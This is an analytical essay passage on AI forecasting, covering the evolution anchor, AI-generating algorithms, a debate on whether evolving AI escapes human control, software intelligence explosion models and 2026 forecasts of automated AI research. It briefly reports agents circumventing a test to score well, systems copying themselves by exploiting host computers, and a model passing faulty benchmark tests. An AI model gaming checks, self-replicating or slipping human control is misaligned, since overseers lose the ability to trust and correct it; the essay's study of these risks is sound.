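The column that includes better algorithms is also hard to interpret. Researchers measure algorithmic progress mainly on networks trained by gradient descent, and better ways to train those networks don't reduce the number of operations needed to rerun evolution. Even if they did, threefold progress each year would use up Cotra's allowance of 100,000 in under 11 years. The dates in the 2050s and later are therefore a better guide to when developers could literally repeat evolution, and even those assume decades of rapid growth.

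### How the forecast fared

Cotra's median of 2052 now looks late to most forecasters, and she had already moved her median to 2040 by 2022. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to underestimated growth rates, citing a 2025 assessment by John Crox. He compared Epoch AI's data with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Computing alone happened to grow 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms contributed the other factor of about 3. Over five years, the actual rate gives a 140,000-fold increase instead of the expected 600-fold.

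About three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithmic progress, which Cotra had expected to add only about 30% a year. She relied mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, of how much computation image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network. The amount had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't optimise directly for a task that nobody has achieved yet. Without that adjustment, the expected growth in effective compute would have been about 4.7-fold, still less than half the actual rate. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains, than on an easy one like matching AlexNet. Cotra had said that she researched algorithmic progress less than any other part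 of the model.

When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the forecast for general AI moved to 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one input was wrong. That may be so, though the new date is still a forecast. The data confirm that effective compute grew faster than expected, but they don't show how much general AI needs.

They show even less about the evolution anchor. Crox corrected how fast developers approach the requirement, but not the requirement itself. The anchor also had little influence on the forecast, which, according to Astral Codex Ten, barely changes if you drop every anchor except the one based on a brain-sized network trained on tasks that take hours to days.

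The fast algorithmic progress makes it less plausible that AI will need anything like evolution's computation, near 10⁴¹ FLOP, because engineers are quickly finding methods that need less of it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also proposed cutting the evolution anchor's weight to 3%, arguing that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient.

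If general AI arrived in 2030 after computing had grown 3.6-fold a year, the largest training run would take about 10²⁹ FLOP, a trillionth of the evolution anchor. That result would be consistent with both Karnofsky's view of the anchor as an upper limit and Yudkowsky's view that it is useless. Researchers could test the anchor directly by evolving agents from scratch in simulated worlds, with steadily larger amounts of computing, and measuring how the agents' abilities grow. They would still have to extrapolate over many orders of magnitude, because the largest experiment they could afford would use a tiny fraction of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

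## Forecasting progress from search that improves its own tools

The evolution anchor estimates how much computing general AI might need, while other forecasts concern how fast AI might progress. If a search improves the system that does the searching, the next round may work better, and progress could accelerate. A coding agent that improves its own editing tools is a small example. A much larger one would be a model that designs and trains a better model, which then does the same.

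Some of these forecasts rest on evolutionary methods or evolutionary theory, while others depend only on AI systems taking over AI research, by whatever method. Results from AlphaEvolve or the Darwin Gödel Machine provide little evidence about an AI researcher that works as people do, by reading, forming a theory and running a few well-chosen experiments.

### AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) made the best-known case for reaching general AI by automated search. Clune, who helped develop MAP-Elites and later the Darwin Gödel Machine, contrasted this with a manual route, in which researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and somebody eventually combines them. He listed 58 candidate blocks, from attention to curriculum learning, and called the list very partial. Combining them would be hard because a block may work well with some of the others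 and badly with the rest, and 58 blocks already make about 1,650 pairs.

The other route is to write an AI-generating algorithm, which learns as much as possible by itself. It would need to learn architectures and learning rules, and to generate the environments its agents train in. Clune considered generating environments the hardest and least studied part.

Clune gave two main reasons for optimism. The first was that learned solutions keep replacing hand-made ones in machine learning. In computer vision, for example, researchers first wrote the whole system by hand, then only the feature detectors, and from about 2012 let the network learn everything. The second was that evolution had already produced the human mind, which made this the only approach certain to work. That claim of certainty is open to the same objections about luck and the environment as the evolution anchor. Clune acknowledged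 that evolution had needed unfathomable amounts of computation, and that nobody yet knew how to get the same result with much less.

Clune thought an AI-generating algorithm was more likely to produce general AI first, but he was very uncertain and gave no date. Seven years later, the leading models don't fit either route well. People designed the transformer, and architecture search has not replaced it. But the manual route has needed far fewer separate parts than Clune's list suggests, because one architecture trained on a great deal of text learned several of the listed abilities. Clune also cited Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods that can use massive computing tend to win in the long run. That observation has held up well, though the winning method so far has been gradient descent.

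### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in *PNAS* in April 2026. The paper warns that AI systems may soon be able to evolve in Darwin's sense, with heritable changes to their components, their learning rules and the conditions in which people deploy them. In what it calls a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as fitness and control which systems reproduce. Every machine-learning method from NEAT to the Darwin Gödel Machine fits this scenario. In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the fitness, and the versions that spread best become common.

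Around 1990, the biologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a small digital ecosystem in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. The first program had 80 instructions. Parasites with only 45 soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying and used their neighbours' instead. Resistant hosts evolved next, and then parasites that exploited the parasites.

The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* summarises why Müller and colleagues expect AI to evolve much faster than life did. An AI system can pass on what it has learned, whereas an animal passes on only its genes. Developers can merge models, and a language model can reuse code from elsewhere and predict which changes are likely to help. All of these already happen under human control, in model merging and program evolution.

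However, fast evolution in an ecosystem would not necessarily speed up AI research. Selection would favour whatever spreads, and Tierra's parasites spread by becoming shorter and losing the ability to copy themselves without a host. The ecosystem scenario is therefore mainly a warning about control. In a breeder scenario, people can select for better research, but the speed of evolution depends on how quickly they can score the candidates.

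The main dispute is over how close the ecosystem scenario is. Müller and colleagues say that some current methods, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, are edging towards it. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people chose the benchmarks that largely determine which of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have offspring. He is right about that system, though some of its agents scored well by circumventing a test, which is a small loss of the breeder's control.

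They also disagree about how breeding affects human control. Farmers select for traits like milk yield or fruit size, which don't help the animal or plant escape. Developers select for intelligence, which according to Müller and colleagues closes the gap that lets people stay in charge. Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster but no harder to control. Chess programs are a poor comparison, though, because they can only choose moves, while a coding agent can run commands and may have internet access. Boudry argues more convincingly that when anyone can download a model's weights, the many users with different tastes are still breeders, much like the thousands of people who bred dogs in different directions.

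Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They accept that this is not yet a result of evolution, which also requires the copies to vary in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread. They argue for acting now because the harm could be large, and they advise restraint about any timescale.

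It is hard to show that either side is wrong without a timescale or a measurable threshold. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) ask for measurable thresholds so that regulators could tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls. One possible measure is how many generations of copies a system produces without a person approving any of them.

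### The feedback condition

Forecasts about automated AI research are more precise about speed. Daniel Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI systems did all the research with a fixed amount of hardware. Better software would let the same computers do more research, but each further improvement would be harder to find.

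Their toy example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. Progress slows down if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling then needs 6 papers, which take two researchers three months, and the third needs 18, which take four researchers four and a half months. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.1 months and so on, and progress speeds up.

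The general condition depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If S is the efficiency of the software and R is all the research done so far, then

S = c · Rʳ,

where c is a constant. For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI researchers now work twice as fast on the same hardware. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is therefore

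2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. With r = 1.2, a doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the last one, but the research goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long. With r = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

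| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Days until software is 32 times as efficient | Days until it is about 1,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 296 | 1,600 |
| 1 | the same | 150 | 300 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 121 | 188 |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 73 | 80 |

Even with r = 0.7, software would become 32 times as efficient in ten months. Eth and Davidson say this is roughly comparable to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from software and hardware together. Progress can therefore stay fast for a while even as it slows, and the large differences between values of r appear later.

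The starting speed matters as much as r. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and they chose one month for the first doubling under full automation largely as an illustration. If that first doubling took six months, every figure in the table would be six times as large. With r = 1.2, a thousandfold gain would then take about three years instead of six months.

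The formula predicts infinite progress in a finite time for any r above 1, and within 275 days for r = 1.2. It must fail before then, because r falls towards zero as the software approaches the best that the hardware can run. Eth and Davidson doubt that this limit is close. By their estimate, a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP between birth and productive adulthood, while by early 2025 developers were already using close to 10²⁶ to train a leading model. The comparison suggests that AI could learn more efficiently, although it equates a brain's operations with a computer's, which Yudkowsky had criticised in the evolution anchor.

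### Estimates of r

To measure r, you compare how fast software efficiency has grown with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
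| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general (a rougher estimate by Eth and Davidson) | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these, and say that Epoch AI's preliminary work on language models gives a value at least as high. But the 90% range for image recognition is wide, running from 0.8, where each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, to 2.4, where each takes 33% less time.

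Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upwards. Fine-tuning and scaffolds add to the progress from training algorithms, and counting them might double r. Counting gains in what models can do, rather than in how efficiently they run, might double it again. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. That favours acceleration, but mainly because of the adjustments, which are less certain than the measurements. For image recognition, the measurements alone would allow either outcome.

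### Ideas and computing

Computing power also grew along with the number of researchers. If faster computers produced part of the progress, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution, and AI researchers on fixed hardware would achieve less than the formula predicts.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Efficiency in image recognition doubled about every nine months. With r = 1.4, cumulative research effort would have doubled about every 12.6 months, so it grew 1.64-fold in nine. Suppose the computing available for experiments grew fourfold a year, the rate that Eth and Davidson give for leading training runs. It then grew 2.83-fold in nine months. Suppose also that people and computing matter equally, so that doubling either one multiplies research output by √2. The combined input to research then grew by

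√(1.64 × 2.83) = 2.15

for each doubling of efficiency. If AI systems take over the research on fixed hardware, a doubling of efficiency doubles the number of researchers but adds no computers, so the combined input grows by only √2, or 1.41. Each doubling would then take 2.15/1.41 = 1.52 times as long as the last. An r that seemed comfortably above 1 now gives a slowdown. In this calculation, progress speeds up only if computing accounts for less than about 16% of the combined input.

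Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. That is true, but it was also true in the past, so the 2.15-fold growth that each doubling required already reflects this benefit.

Their other replies are stronger because they describe things automated researchers could do better than past researchers. Automated researchers could check each experiment for mistakes beforehand, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and study every result in depth. They could also learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also concentrate on prompts and scaffolds, which need no large training runs.

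Whether this would be enough depends on what limits research. As in the search over training recipes, better proposals would still need tests that take a lot of compute, small experiments could give misleading results, and the base model would limit what a scaffold can add.

Training time is another obstacle. If it takes three months to train a new model, the researchers can't become twice as good every month through new models alone. Developers could shorten the runs as algorithms improve, but a developer that uses a doubling in efficiency to halve the length of a run can't also use it to train a larger model in the original time.

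### Forecasts made in 2026

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made one of the most optimistic dated forecasts. He puts the chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor without human help at 30% by the end of 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028.

His main evidence is how quickly models have improved on tasks that AI researchers do. On CORE-Bench, where an agent has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code, the best score rose from 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. On MLE-Bench, a set of 75 data-science contests, it rose from 16.9% to 64.4% in 16 months. The results were weaker on PostTrainBench, which is closer to building a successor. Agents had to fine-tune small open models, and the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions tuned by the developers' own researchers.

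Clark doesn't think AI can invent radical new ideas yet, but he doubts it needs to. He argues that most progress in AI comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He still expects research to need some creativity, which is why his forecast is for 2028 rather than 2027. AI has shown only modest signs of creativity so far. When mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, it produced 13 solutions, only one of which they considered interesting.

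Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports a similar rise in ability but gives about half the probability. The post estimates a 26% chance that, by the end of 2028, AI will automate research at a leading company so fully that firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%. The estimate was about 15% earlier in the year.

The increase came mostly from software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Redwood Research estimates that for easily checked tasks that need no new ideas, this length is somewhere between a month and several years, about 20 times as long as on METR's own set of tasks. The length is greater because mistakes along the way do little harm,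 as in program evolution. The model writes a set of tests and keeps changing its program until they pass.

Most AI research can't be tested automatically with little computing. Writing a faster version of a known method can be, as can some experiments with prompts and scaffolds, but many other experiments take a lot of computing or need judgement to set up and interpret. Redwood Research tried using AI agents for both kinds of work. In two large software projects, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task that people had already optimised well, they made progress worth between a few days and just over a week of work. They were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments, which were also the most common edits in the runs of evolutionary coding agents.

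This explains the difference between the two forecasts better than a disagreement about the facts does. Nearly all of Clark's benchmarks have an automatic score, and he concedes that kernel design, one of his examples, is unusually easy to check. The benchmarks therefore measure the part of research where AI systems do best. Redwood Research accounts for this in its lower estimate, although the estimate's author calls the forecasts unstable and expects to revise them.

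The post also reports a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 biological anchors forecast and now works at METR. Her median date for AI systems that contribute more to AI research than people do is early 2030, about a year before Redwood Research's. Redwood Research expects AI to take about 1.75 years to go from that stage to outperforming the top human experts in every important field of research that people can do remotely, if it reaches that stage before 2035. That pace is fast, but slower than the pace in several rows of the feedback table.

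In an essay, Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress could stall, AI could do most of the work while people set the direction, or AI systems could build their own successors. The company considers a stall unlikely and thinks it is probably heading for the second future. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with the newest model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because people tend to overestimate such gains. Clark co-wrote the essay, so it is not independent support for his forecast.

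Anthropic also tested judgement, where it says people still lead. It asked models for the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, without showing them what happened later. Another model, given the outcome, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. On an equal mix of the two, the best model would win about 42% of the time, so these results show that the models' judgement is improving but not that it is better than the researchers'.

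### Five tests

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of research on self-improving systems, concluded at the end of September that no study has yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement. It found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The survey compares the evidence on independent testing, control of resources, transfer and results over several rounds. With a date added, these are also reasonable tests for a forecast.

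| Test | Clark | Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Do the gains remain at equal budgets? | Gives scores, mostly without costs | Assumes an AI budget roughly equal to a person's cost |
| Do they hold on problems kept out of the search and training? | Mostly public benchmarks | Some tasks with no solutions online, but it keeps the details private |
| Do they transfer to new base models? | One alignment result has not yet carried over to a production model | Not tested, and gains on software carry over only partly to AI research |
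| Does the rate of improvement rise, as well as the level? | Cites growing task lengths, but doesn't isolate the effect of AI research | Reports faster growth on easily checked tasks |
| Is there a dated outcome? | About 60% by the end of 2028 | 26% by the end of 2028 |

Clark's evidence is weakest on held-out problems. He calls SWE-bench a reliable measure of coding ability and cites Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9%. That score is on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems include the roughly 82 with faulty tests. The model failed only about 30 problems, so it passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed what the tests required or seen the solutions in training, but in any case the score can't reflect skill alone. Clark says he knows each benchmark has flaws and relies on the overall trend. That is a fair defence against random errors, but not against a bias that many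 benchmarks share, such as one caused by automatic scoring.

The rate of improvement is the most direct test of feedback, and neither forecast passes it yet. According to Anthropic, the length of task that models can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. The rate did increase, but developers were also spending more on computing. An experimenter could isolate the feedback by giving several generations of models the same hardware and time, with no human help, and asking each to improve the same training procedure. If each generation's improved procedure then produced the next model, and the gains per month on held-out tasks kept growing, the system would be speeding itself up. Hyperagents came closest to this kind of experiment, though with scaffolds, and the gains levelled off.

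Both forecasts have a date, but they describe different events. A model might be able to train a successor on its own, as Clark predicts, while a company with human researchers still progresses much faster. In that case, the event Redwood Research forecasts would not have happened. Who judges the outcome also matters. Clark mentions OpenAI's goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and OpenAI announced that month that it had reached the goal by its own measurements.

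A clear result would not settle which forecaster reasons better. If both had forecast the same event, the odds would shift by 60/26, or about 2.3 to 1, in Clark's favour if it happened by the end of 2028, and by 74/40, or about 1.9 to 1, in Redwood Research's favour if it didn't. Clark says that a miss would reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods, but he gives a miss a 40% chance himself, and a shortage of computing power or a political decision to slow down could also cause one.

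Redwood Research also predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will complete half of the easily checked software tasks that would take a person years to decades, as long as the tasks need few new ideas. Success would support its account of why models do well on such tasks. Finding out whether the same models can speed up AI research would require testing them on work that is hard to check.
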